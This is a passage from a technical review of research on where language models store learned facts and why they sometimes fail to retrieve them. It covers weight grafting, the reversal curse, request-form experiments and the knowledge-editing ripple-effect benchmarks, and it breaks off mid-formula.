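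It matters much more to anyone who wants to remove a fact. If ROME works by overriding, a model that now places the tower in Rome may still have "Paris" in its weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, extend the dispute to methods that try to delete unwanted content by changing only the parameters thought to contain it. For deletion, a change that only outweighs the old answer would not be enough.

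## Film casts learned by fine-tuning: where the model retrieves them

ROME puts a new fact where the editor chooses, in a matrix that processes the subject. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change every weight in every layer, and it isn't obvious from the finished model which changes matter. Suppose a model learns from training text that Tom Cruise and Josh Hartnett starred in a film together. It might add Hartnett to its representation of Cruise as soon as it reads Cruise's name, or retrieve Hartnett's name only when it is about to name a co-star. Nief and colleagues tested this with dynamic weight grafting and found that models do both, in proportions that differ a good deal from one model to another.

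### Recall of facts from pretraining

The idea that retrieval happens at the name comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Mor Geva and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" using facts from their original training. They stopped the last position from attending to certain earlier positions over several adjacent layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining words cut it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject, and this held for prompts that put the two in a different order.

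By that point the vector at the subject's last token has accumulated a lot of information. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to it and measured what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, a build-up they call enrichment. When they cancelled the output of ten early feed-forward layers in a row, the share fell by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

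Attention layers usually complete the retrieval. For 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer wrote a vector at the last position whose top token was the model's final answer. Feed-forward layers did so for 31.3%. In 30.2% of the attention cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head mapped the subject to the answer. So even on this account, attention weights store some of the knowledge as well as moving information between positions.

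### Adding information and passing it on

These experiments block or replace activations, so they share the weakness of activation patching described earlier. For example, fine-tuning could store the Cruise–Hartnett pairing entirely in the feed-forward weights of layer 5, so that they write "Hartnett" into the stream at "Cruise". An attention head in layer 12, whose weights have not changed, could then copy "Hartnett" to the end of the prompt. If an experimenter pasted that head's output into the original model, the model would answer "Hartnett", and the head would appear to have learned the fact even though it only copied it.

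Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, write a component's output as f(z, W), where z is its input and W its weights. Fine-tuning may change both, so pasting the fine-tuned output f(z′, W′) measures the combined effect of both changes. Changing one at a time separates their effects. Any improvement from f(z, W′), which uses the old input and new weights, comes from what the component's own weights learned. Any improvement from f(z′, W), which uses the new input and old weights, comes from information that other components added.

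Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, arrived at the same remedy, swapping weights, while studying how models learn to follow instructions. They found that the behaviour probably originated in components in shallow layers, while attention heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed the output of those components.

### Switching weights in the middle of a sentence

Dynamic weight grafting makes the same kind of swap at chosen token positions. This is possible because a transformer can process a prompt one token at a time, storing the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. The procedure has three steps at each token.

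1. The experimenter's program loads the fine-tuned weights for the components selected at this position. All other components keep their original weights.
2. The model processes the token. Its attention layers read the cache for earlier tokens and add this token's keys and values to it.
3. The program restores the original weights and moves to the next token.

The weights used at each token produce that token's cache entries. Fine-tuned weights at "Cruise" can therefore affect the answer only through the cache entries they produce. Fine-tuned weights at the last token must use the original model's representation of "Cruise", unless the experimenter has grafted that position too.

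The mixture mostly did not produce nonsense, although fine-tuning could have shifted the two models' internal vectors too far apart to combine. Some grafts did leave the model assigning much of its probability to common words such as "the".

### One thousand invented films

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B (32 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). They generated 1,000 films, each with two actors, a title, a main character, a genre, a city and box-office takings. They used five article templates and five shorter ones, some of them questions with answers, to turn these into just under 10,000 training texts. In the main dataset, the films were invented and the actors real. A second dataset used invented actors, and a third shuffled the casts of real films, so that, for example, Keanu Reeves appeared in *The Departed* alongside Meryl Streep. The results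 were similar for all three, even though training on the shuffled casts had to override facts the model might already have learned.

A typical test prompt, "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", leaves out the film's title, so the model has to link the two actors without it. An answer counts as correct if the first token of the co-star's name is among the model's five most probable next tokens. The table shows the results when the researchers used all the fine-tuned weights at some positions and none at the others.

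| Where the model used fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Full or nearly full recovery in all four models |
| Everywhere except those two places | Close to zero in all four |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Everywhere except the last token | Close to zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
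| Everywhere except the first actor's name | Better than the last token alone, except in Gemma |

Fine-tuned weights at two places, the first actor's name and the last token, are therefore enough to retrieve the co-star, and without them the model retrieves almost nothing. In the enrichment route, fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star to the residual stream at the first actor's name, and later computation reads it out. In the recall route, fine-tuned weights at the last token retrieve the co-star even though the vectors at the name contain nothing about him.

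Nief and colleagues conclude that either route can be sufficient, but the two are far from equally effective. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, using fine-tuned weights everywhere except the last token achieved almost nothing, so enrichment alone can't have helped much there. Enrichment did help when the last token also had fine-tuned weights, raising Gemma from 53% to nearly the fully fine-tuned model's 100%. The imbalance may arise because fine-tuning also taught the models what kind of text should follow these prompts. Without that training at the last token, a model may have the co-star's name available but still continue with "the".

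In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, there was also a large gap between grafting only the last token and grafting everything except the name, so words in between, such as "starred" or "movie", must have contributed something. Nief and colleagues suggest that these positions also extract the pairing and that the last token collects it from them, but they did not pursue this. They also tested whether the recall route depends on the last position or on the preposition "with", which is part of the relation. A prompt ending in "A: An actor named" gave similar results, so the route depends on the position.

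The scoring is generous. Of five randomly chosen outputs from Gemma with only the last token grafted, four would count as correct, but the right name came first in only one. In another, the right token, "Uta", had a probability of 0.8%, while "John" had 90.1%. So the 53% figure doesn't mean the model would name the right co-star half the time. Counting only the top answer gives the same overall pattern, but each route alone looks weaker.

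The last-token weights must have used the first actor's identity, not merely made certain answers more likely, because five fixed guesses would cover only a small part of 1,000 co-stars. Those outputs still partly fit the output-level explanation. Nearly all the top candidates were first names or fragments of them, as we would expect if the weights had also learned that an actor's name comes next.

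### Inside the recall route

To separate the pairings from the style of the prompts, Nief and colleagues needed a model that had learned the style without the pairings. Models trained only on sentences that put Cruise before Hartnett are known to fail at naming Cruise when a prompt starts with Hartnett. They therefore trained one model on a single order and another on both, then grafted components from the second into the first at the last token. Both models had seen the same names and the same kinds of sentence, so any gain had to come from training on the order the first model hadn't seen.

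An attention layer selects earlier positions and gathers information from them. A final matrix, O, then converts this information into the vector that the layer adds to the stream. Grafting O and the feed-forward layers worked nearly as well as grafting all of attention and the feed-forward layers. Leaving out O and grafting only the feed-forward layers reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. A feed-forward layer has two main steps, reading from the stream and writing to it. Grafting either step together with O recovered some accuracy, but good performance required both steps.

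Nief and colleagues interpret this to mean that the output of O triggers a lookup in the late feed-forward layers. In the memory view, O helps form the key and the feed-forward layers supply the value. The evidence comes mainly from Gemma and Llama, because recall at the last token was weak in the other two models to begin with.

A further experiment combined three models, starting with a pretrained model not trained on any of the films. At the first actor's name, the researchers replaced its attention weights with those of a second model, fine-tuned on similar texts about other actors. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, they again used the second model's attention weights, but took O and the feed-forward layers from a third model, trained on the tested pairings. Accuracy reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. The weights used at the name had never been trained on these pairings,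 so the pairings must have come from the weights used at the last token. This is the best evidence in the study that a fact can be retrieved without enrichment.

This result also appears to conflict with the earlier finding that attention does most of the extracting. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to method, since knockouts destroy information that grafts leave in place. But the two studies also used different models, and the earlier one examined facts from pretraining, while Nief and colleagues examined facts from fine-tuning. The importance of O may partly reconcile the findings. Geva and colleagues found heads that map subjects to answers by examining the product of two matrices, one of which was the head's part of O.

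Architecture may also explain some of the disagreement. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early feed-forward layers play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, but that attention matters more than feed-forward layers in Qwen models.

### Milder training and real articles

Ten passes over repetitive templates is heavy training for a small model and caused some forgetting. Nief and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a tenth of the learning rate and 10,000 additional texts from web pages and film reviews. The pattern was the same, but each route alone recovered less, so some of the striking single-route results may depend on how heavily the model was trained.

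The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, along with five model-written rewordings of each article. Using the fine-tuned weights at only the first entity and the last token again recovered nearly all of the performance, while using them everywhere else did no better than the pretrained model. Enrichment and recall on their own were so much weaker than with the templates that the researchers also reported whether the right token was among the top 50. Twenty articles is a small sample, and information about some of the films could have been public before their release. The need for the two places together looks robust, but the claim that one is often enough rests mainly on templated text.

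### One fact in two places

If a model can retrieve the same pairing at the name and again at the last token, the fact has no single location. After an edit that changes only what the model writes at "Cruise", the model may still produce Hartnett through the recall route. The model may also have learned the pairing even if a probe finds nothing about Hartnett at "Cruise".

The routes should also differ in how far they let a fact spread. Enrichment puts the co-star into a vector that the model can use for any later question about Cruise, as the shared-representation explanation assumes. Recall starts from the vector at the last token, which depends on the wording of the whole question, so it would be more likely to fail when the question is worded in an unfamiliar way.

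Feng and colleagues give evidence that where a fact is stored affects what a model can do with it. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo-7b on two kinds of fact. After learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model should say that people in his city speak Japanese. After learning that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, it should name him as mayor of the city that contains a certain temple. Training only the early layers produced the first kind of inference but not the second, and training only the late layers did the reverse. This is probably because the model needs "Tokyo" early so that later layers can turn it into "Japanese", but can use the fact about the mayor only after it has worked out which city the temple is in.

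For models larger than the four in the film experiments, the evidence for two routes is indirect and concerns facts from pretraining. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The year influenced the answer in two ways. In early to middle layers, it changed the vector at Ronaldo's name. From the middle layers onward, the last position also received information directly from the year, and upper feed-forward layers turned that information into a preference for Real Madrid over Juventus. The two effects were additive, and both occurred in most prompts. This resembles enrichment and recall, but it shows where the year enters the computation, and the weights may store the fact elsewhere.

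In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found redundancy even in how a model processes the name. For 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a minimal set of layers whose processing of a name such as "Angela Merkel" was enough for the model to give her mother tongue. They filled the skipped layers with vectors from a prompt about someone else. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and about 80% had at least one alternative set. In Llama, the usual set ended at about layer 5 on average and the alternative at about layer 14. They leave open whether a model ever uses the alternative without interference. A layer in the set may supply part of the fact or only convert it into a form that later layers can use.

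## Biographies and forms of question: why a learned fact may not be retrieved

Retrieval at the last token depends on how a question is worded, so a model could learn a fact thoroughly and still fail to give it when asked in an unfamiliar form. Researchers have produced this failure many times with invented facts. In most cases, it seems to happen because training attached the answer to one internal vector and the question produces a different one.

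### Facts that depend on the sentences before them

The biographies in *Physics of Language Models*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, describe 100,000 invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, in six sentences that always come in that order. The person's name appears only in the first sentence, and the rest use pronouns. A small model trained from scratch on these biographies, and then on questions about half the people, could rarely answer questions about the other half.

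Its accuracy there averaged 9.7%, but it was 33% for birth dates, the first detail after the name. This suggests that the model had tied later details to earlier ones instead of to the name alone. To predict Anya Forger's employer, a model can use everything earlier in her biography, so it may learn that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta. This rule predicts the training text perfectly but is useless when a question gives only the name. Linear probes supported this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them to predict each detail from the model's final-layer vectors at six points in the biography, one just before each detail. Accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the point just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%.

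When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%. The probes could now predict all six details at the first point, before the biography had stated any of them, so the facts had become linked to the person's name. Five rewordings in a fixed order gave only 41% accuracy, while five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%. This fits the diagnosis, because shuffling stops the model from relying on whichever details usually come first.

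Varied text about some people can also help a model retrieve facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about only these people. Accuracy for the original group, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the extra biographies with general text did not have this effect. Apparently the model learned from the second group to store this kind of detail at the person's name, and did the same for the first group.

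### "A is B" and "B is A"

Varied wording does not help with every kind of question. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description came first in another set of 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all of which kept the name and description in the original order.

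When prompts followed the order used in training, the largest model (175 billion parameters) gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. The score for descriptions was lower partly because they are harder to match word for word. When the order was reversed, the model scored 0.0% for names and 0.1% for descriptions. Given a description, it did not even assign the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training set. Training also included a third set of facts in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed, but this made no difference. Models can easily reverse a fact that is stated in the prompt, so they are capable of the necessary logic.

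Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation that fits the shared-representation account. Training on "A is B" may change the vector at A so that it carries information about B, because this helps to predict the next words. This can happen without the vector at B coming to carry information about A. A question that mentions only the film doesn't contain the name "Daphne Barrington", so the model never computes the vector that training changed.

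GPT-4 also showed a hint of the same effect with facts about real people. It could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and its developer may have trained it not to discuss private individuals.

The training objective contributes to the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept left-to-right prediction but trained on every text a second time in reverse, with names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. But when Allen-Zhu and Li trained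 a model to fill in blanks in the biographies, it still could not answer most questions about employers or cities, apparently because it had learned to predict each hidden word from the words closest to it, such as a city from its state.

### One capital, eight forms of request

A model can fail to retrieve a fact even when the question keeps the order of the training sentence. A model that has learned "The capital of X is Y" may complete "The capital of X is" correctly but not "The capital of X:". Jang and colleagues (October 2026) call these variants request forms and designed an experiment to separate learning a fact from learning to retrieve it through a given form.

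Two copies of Pythia-410M went through two stages of training. In the first, one copy read 1,000 invented capitals in five forms: a statement, a label ("Capital of X: Y"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction ("Name the capital of X: Y"). The other copy read the same facts only as statements, with the same total amount of text. In the second stage, both copies read the same text, which gave 1,000 new capitals only as statements, about eleven times each. The test covered 300 of the new capitals in eight forms. Neither copy had seen any of these forms in training except the plain statement. The table shows average accuracy over eight runs.

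| Request form | First stage: statements only (%) | First stage: five forms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |

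Judging by the statement form, both copies had learned the new capitals about equally well. But the copy trained only on statements gave none of them in the list form, which starts with a dash, and training it four times as long on the new facts did not help. The gap between the two forms was still close to the maximum when Jang and colleagues ranked only the 2,000 invented capitals against one another, so the copy's failure was not just that it continued with something other than a capital.

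The other copy's success has limits. Its list form is the label form from the first stage with a dash in front. It improved only a little on "X's capital is" and "X capital:", the two test forms that share no pair of adjacent tokens with the earlier training. So the first stage taught the model to retrieve new facts mainly through forms close to those it had practised.

Most of what the model learned in the first stage did not depend on the facts. On the list and colon forms, accuracy averaged 1.2% after statements alone. It reached 68.1% when the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, and 94.4% when that stage covered currencies instead of capitals. Practice on a few of the new facts also helped the rest. When 5% of them appeared in the five forms, list accuracy for capitals that appeared only as statements rose to 38.1%. Rewording the same 5% as other statements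 left it at 0.3%.

The same pattern appeared with currencies, populations, founders and birth years, and in other models. However, Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 60.3% on the list form without any practice, presumably because its pretraining data included many such lists. In Pythia-410M, the last words of the prompt mattered most. Ending the list form in "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy from 0% to 94.8%, while adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request had almost no effect.

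### The vector just before the answer

Because the prompt's ending matters, Jang and colleagues examined the residual stream at its last token, which they call the context state. Replacing the list form's context state with the statement form's raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap cut accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Swapping the vector at the country's name had no effect, so no information was missing there.

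The pasted state doesn't contain the answer. It worked nearly as well when it came from a prompt about another country (95.1%) or about a currency (94.6%), and the model still gave the capital of the country in the prompt it was pasted into. Later layers must have taken the country from elsewhere in that prompt, and the context state determined whether they could retrieve its capital. Much of the effect comes from a single direction. Jang and colleagues subtracted the context state of "The value of X:" from that of "The value of X is" and added the difference to the list form, which raised its accuracy to 92.1%.

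At the input to the first layer, the swap only replaces a colon with "is". Even at layer 4, the state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% of answers. By layer 6, that state restored only about 2%, while states from prompts that named a country still restored at least 70%, so by then the context state contained more than the identity of the last word.

Earlier training on request forms changes how these states develop. For each new capital, Jang and colleagues compared the context states of the statement and list forms layer by layer, using cosine similarity after subtracting the average state. The two states began alike but drifted apart in the later layers of the copy trained only on statements, while they stayed much closer together in the copy trained on five forms. Pythia-1.4B, a larger model of the same family, showed the same pattern. This alone doesn't show that having similar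 states helps retrieval. States in the last layers already reflect the coming answer, so any model that answers both forms correctly would probably have similar states there.

### Moving the vector while the model learns

In a further experiment, Jang and colleagues changed the context state only during training. They took the copy trained on statements alone and trained it on the same second-stage text as before. In each sentence about a new capital, they added a vector to the layer-4 context state just before the capital. This vector was the average difference between the context states for another request form and those for the statement form, computed on first-stage facts. For each sentence, they picked the list, label or question form at random, or added no vector.

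After 1,200 training steps, they removed the shift and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form whose vector they had not used. As a control, they repeated the training with random shifts of the same size.

| Model and facts | No shift (%) | Random shift (%) | Shift towards other forms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4 | 10.0 | 94.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6 | 33.2 | 90.4 |
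| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2 | 72.2 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6 | 44.5 | 98.3 |

The sentences were identical in all three conditions, and accuracy on the statement form stayed above 99% in each. Only the model's internal state while learning each fact differed, and this changed which requests could later retrieve the fact. For Pythia-410M, the shift worked better than writing 5% of the new facts in the five request forms, which gave 71.8% on the same test.

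The test form, "The capital of X:", resembles the three forms used for the shift because all four end in a colon. The experiment shows that a fact learned in one state can be retrieved from nearby states, but not that the shift would help with a form unlike any of the three. Random shifts also produced gains, especially in Qwen, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from variety alone.

The algebra for a single training step suggests why the shift works. In that algebra, training on one subject changes the answer for another in proportion to how much their keys overlap. If the context state supplies part of the key, the same should hold for two ways of asking about one subject. Training only on statements would then link the capital to keys that barely overlap with those produced after a colon. Shifting the state during training, or aligning the states beforehand, would increase the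 overlap.

### Mixing questions with the biographies

Developers usually teach a model to answer questions after it has learned the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried training on biographies and questions together from the start. Even with one biography per person, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions it had never seen. It first learned the answers from the question data, then linked them to the biographies of the same people, and only later used that link to answer questions about everyone else.

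Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, investigated why mixing helps in models that have already been pretrained. They fine-tuned models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them, either in two stages or mixed together. A March 2026 version lists accuracy on the other half for each attribute, in the order the attributes appear in the biographies.

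| Model and training | Average (%) | Birth date | Birth city | University | Job | Employer | Blood type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, two-stage | 35.9 | 78.9 | 47.8 | 21.7 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mixed | 74.7 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 51.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B, two-stage | 10.5 | 9.2 | 17.2 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 19.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B, mixed | 48.9 | 57.3 | 61.4 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 35.2 | 24.2 |

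Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the model has a representation of each fact that doesn't depend on format. They compared the vectors Llama computes just before stating someone's job in a biography and just before answering a question about that job. After mixed training, 76% of these pairs were similar enough to pass a threshold that separated successful from failed answers, compared with only 20% after two-stage training. Forgetting does not explain the gap, since Llama reproduced at least 97.2% of the biographical facts after either kind of training.

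The threshold is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured similarity only in selected directions. They chose these partly because the two vectors differed more along them when the model failed. A probe trained on the question vectors gave more independent support. It could also read most details from the two-stage model's biography vectors, but few from that model's vectors for new questions. The researchers call this causal evidence, but a probe alone cannot show causation.

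"Format" may also be a misleading name for the mismatch, which came mainly from the long text before the fact and much less from the difference between a statement and a question. Shortening the biography to the name and the one relevant sentence nearly eliminated the gap between biography and question vectors, even after two-stage training. Another test supports this explanation. For jobs, a probe given only the name and the start of the relevant sentence reached 81.6% of its full-biography accuracy after mixed training, but 47.8% after two-stage training. This is the failure Allen-Zhu and Li had found, in which the model relies on earlier details instead of the name.

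### How many questions are enough

Two-stage training can work, as the varied biographies show. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) derive conditions under which it works in a simplified model with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. In their setting, R interchangeable phrases, such as "was born in" and "hails from", can link a subject to its answer. Pretraining presents each common fact with K of these phrases. Fine-tuning then presents M of the common facts as questions, each made up of a subject and a question-format marker, with no linking phrase.

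The model stores each fact partly through the phrases that accompanied it. Fine-tuning has to connect the question marker to those phrases, and once it has, facts that never appeared as questions become retrievable too. If M is large enough relative to R, the error rate on those other facts is, with high probability, at most

R × exp(−MK² / 2R²)

With 50 phrases and five per fact, 2,000 questions lower this limit to about 0.2%. With one phrase per fact, reaching the same limit takes 50,000 questions. When MK/R is too small, the error rate cannot fall below a fixed level, even though the model has stored the facts. This would explain why extra people with varied biographies helped the others. Questions about the extra people would connect the question format to phrases that everyone's biographies share.

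Xu and Chen also find that too much fine-tuning can link the taught answers to the question marker, whatever the subject. This would be the kind of leakage that the output-level explanation describes. Their theory assumes that token vectors are at right angles, so it can't describe leakage between similar subjects. But its main trends held when they trained GPT-2 on facts about films and their directors, where accuracy rose with both the number of questions and the number of phrasings.

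### What kinds of fact and text work in Gemini

The experiments so far used small models and mostly templated text. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran nearly 4,000 experiments on two much larger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. After LoRA fine-tuning on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, after its training data ended, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. When it was instead fine-tuned on conversations in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal, another model could correctly identify the tone of its replies 96.3% of the time.

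To find out what made the difference, they varied the number, kind and subject of the facts, the format of the training text and the type of test. They kept the amount of training text per fact roughly constant, and used only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when the prompt supplied the fact.

Accuracy depended little on whether the facts concerned real things, invented ones or a character for the model to play, and much more on format. It was generally highest when training and test had the same format, but models trained on questions and answers completed Wikipedia-style articles better than models trained on such articles. Training on articles did not help with questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have difficulty retrieving facts embedded in long documents. The biography experiments make this plausible, because an article also lets a model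 predict a fact from the sentences before it, while a short question forces it to use the subject and the relation. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* likewise reports 48% retention of facts taught through tasks such as question answering, but only 17% when the same content appeared in translation exercises.

Other findings have little to do with format. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact number, for example answering 912 donors instead of 578. Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation for this. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even with proportionally more training text. Tasks that required using a taught fact in a longer chain of reasoning were difficult whatever the format.

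### A shared vector as a condition of retrieval

For the failures in Pythia, a suitable context state is nearly necessary for retrieval, since replacing it blocked nearly every answer the model could otherwise give. It is less necessary in Qwen, where the same replacement lowered accuracy on the statement form only from 99.9% to 55.0%, so Qwen has other ways to reach the fact.

Even with a shared vector at the end of the prompt, the model can retrieve the answer only if it has linked it to something in the question. In the single-version biographies, the model had linked the answer to details that the question left out, and in the reversal experiments it had learned the link in one direction only. The right context state would not have helped much in either case.

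The output-level explanation accounts for little of this. If training had simply made certain capitals more likely, they should also have become more likely after a colon. The first stage helped even when its answers were wrong or were currencies, so it can't have worked by making the right capitals more probable. It seems to have brought the vectors for different requests closer together before training on the new facts began.

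A model's failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't learned the fact, especially if the question looks unlike the training text. This is less certain for large models, because the causal experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models are pretrained on many more forms of request. Gemini's poor results with articles show that size alone did not solve the problem, but no one changed Gemini's internal vectors to see whether the cause was the same.

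## Do taught facts reach the conclusions that follow from them?

The retrieval tests measured whether a model could give the taught answer itself, but a fact also has consequences. Suppose a model learns that the musician Prince had a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. It should then also accept that Nicholas had a sibling called Prince, while its answer for the name of Prince's mother should not change.

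Such questions distinguish the two explanations of spread better than rewording does, but a model can also fail them because it can't supply the second fact they require.

### What should change with an edit, and what should not

The Prince example comes from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). In the paper, "ripple effects" are the further changes that an edit logically requires. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test, shown here for the edit that gives Prince an extra sibling.

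| Criterion | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? | Is the taught name the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Yes | No |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes | No |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes | Yes |
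| Preservation | Which other sibling does Prince have? | No | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No | No |

The last column matters for the output-level explanation because a model that had merely become more likely to output "Nicholas Carminowe" would pass the tests of aliasing and of the second kind of composition but fail the others.

Cohen and colleagues took 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made up 2,000 false ones, half of them about popular subjects. They edited models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. Their scoring favours the editing methods. It leaves out edits that failed on the taught sentence, as well as test questions that depend on facts the model didn't know. It also counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the 20 tokens the model may write.

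Even so, average accuracy was only 38–66%. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on the other criteria varied widely, and GPT-2 XL did badly on four of them.

| Method (GPT-2 XL) | Relation specificity (%) | Logical generalisation (%) | Compositionality I (%) | Compositionality II (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 34.4 | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| ROME | 37.6 | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
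| MEMIT | 39.1 | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 |

ROME scored almost equally on the two kinds of composition. If it had only made the taught name more likely, it should have done much better on the second kind, where that name is the right answer. The questions differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that ROME did more than that. The relation specificity score points to a change in the vector at the subject. After a ROME edit, the model correctly answered fewer than two in five questions about the subject's other attributes, though it had answered all of them correctly before.

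The question about Paisley Park Records never mentions Prince, so the model has to identify him as the label's founder before the edited layer. If "Prince" becomes available only in a later layer, the edited weights don't receive the key that would retrieve the new value.

When an edited model failed, it usually did not give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures after ROME edits for each of three models. The model gave the old answer in 20–27% of them, avoided answering in 31–45%, using words such as "unknown", and in the rest named something wrong or wrote unrelated text. So the edits changed the answers to most of these questions, but did not make them correct. Edits to popular subjects, which have more facts attached to them, did worse. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

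Cohen and colleagues also put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing any weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90%, depending on the group of facts. The models could therefore draw many of the conclusions when the fact was in the prompt. Logical generalisation was again the exception. GPT-3 scored between 31% and 69% on it, partly because it often declined to answer. *ChainEdit* (2025), which adds logical rules to the editing process, still describes logical generalisation as the most challenging category.

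### Editing methods three years later

Newer methods have not solved the problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on RippleEdits with GPT-J. They measured the share of facts that should change that the model got right after the edit, and the share of facts that should stay the same that it got right before the edit but wrong afterwards.

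| Method | Due to change, and now right (%) | Due to stay, but disturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 64.7 |

The first column isn't comparable with the 2023 averages, because those also include tests of what should stay the same. An edit was slightly more likely to spoil a fact it should have left alone than to update one it should have changed. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit, did best on both measures. AlphaEdit disturbed the most facts that should have stayed the same, although it was designed to protect old knowledge.

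The geometry of the edit may explain AlphaEdit's result. Huang and colleagues derive a limit on what an editor can do if it must leave a neighbouring fact's output exactly as it was and may not exceed a set size of weight update. The largest change it can make to the edited fact's own output is then proportional to

√(1 − d²)

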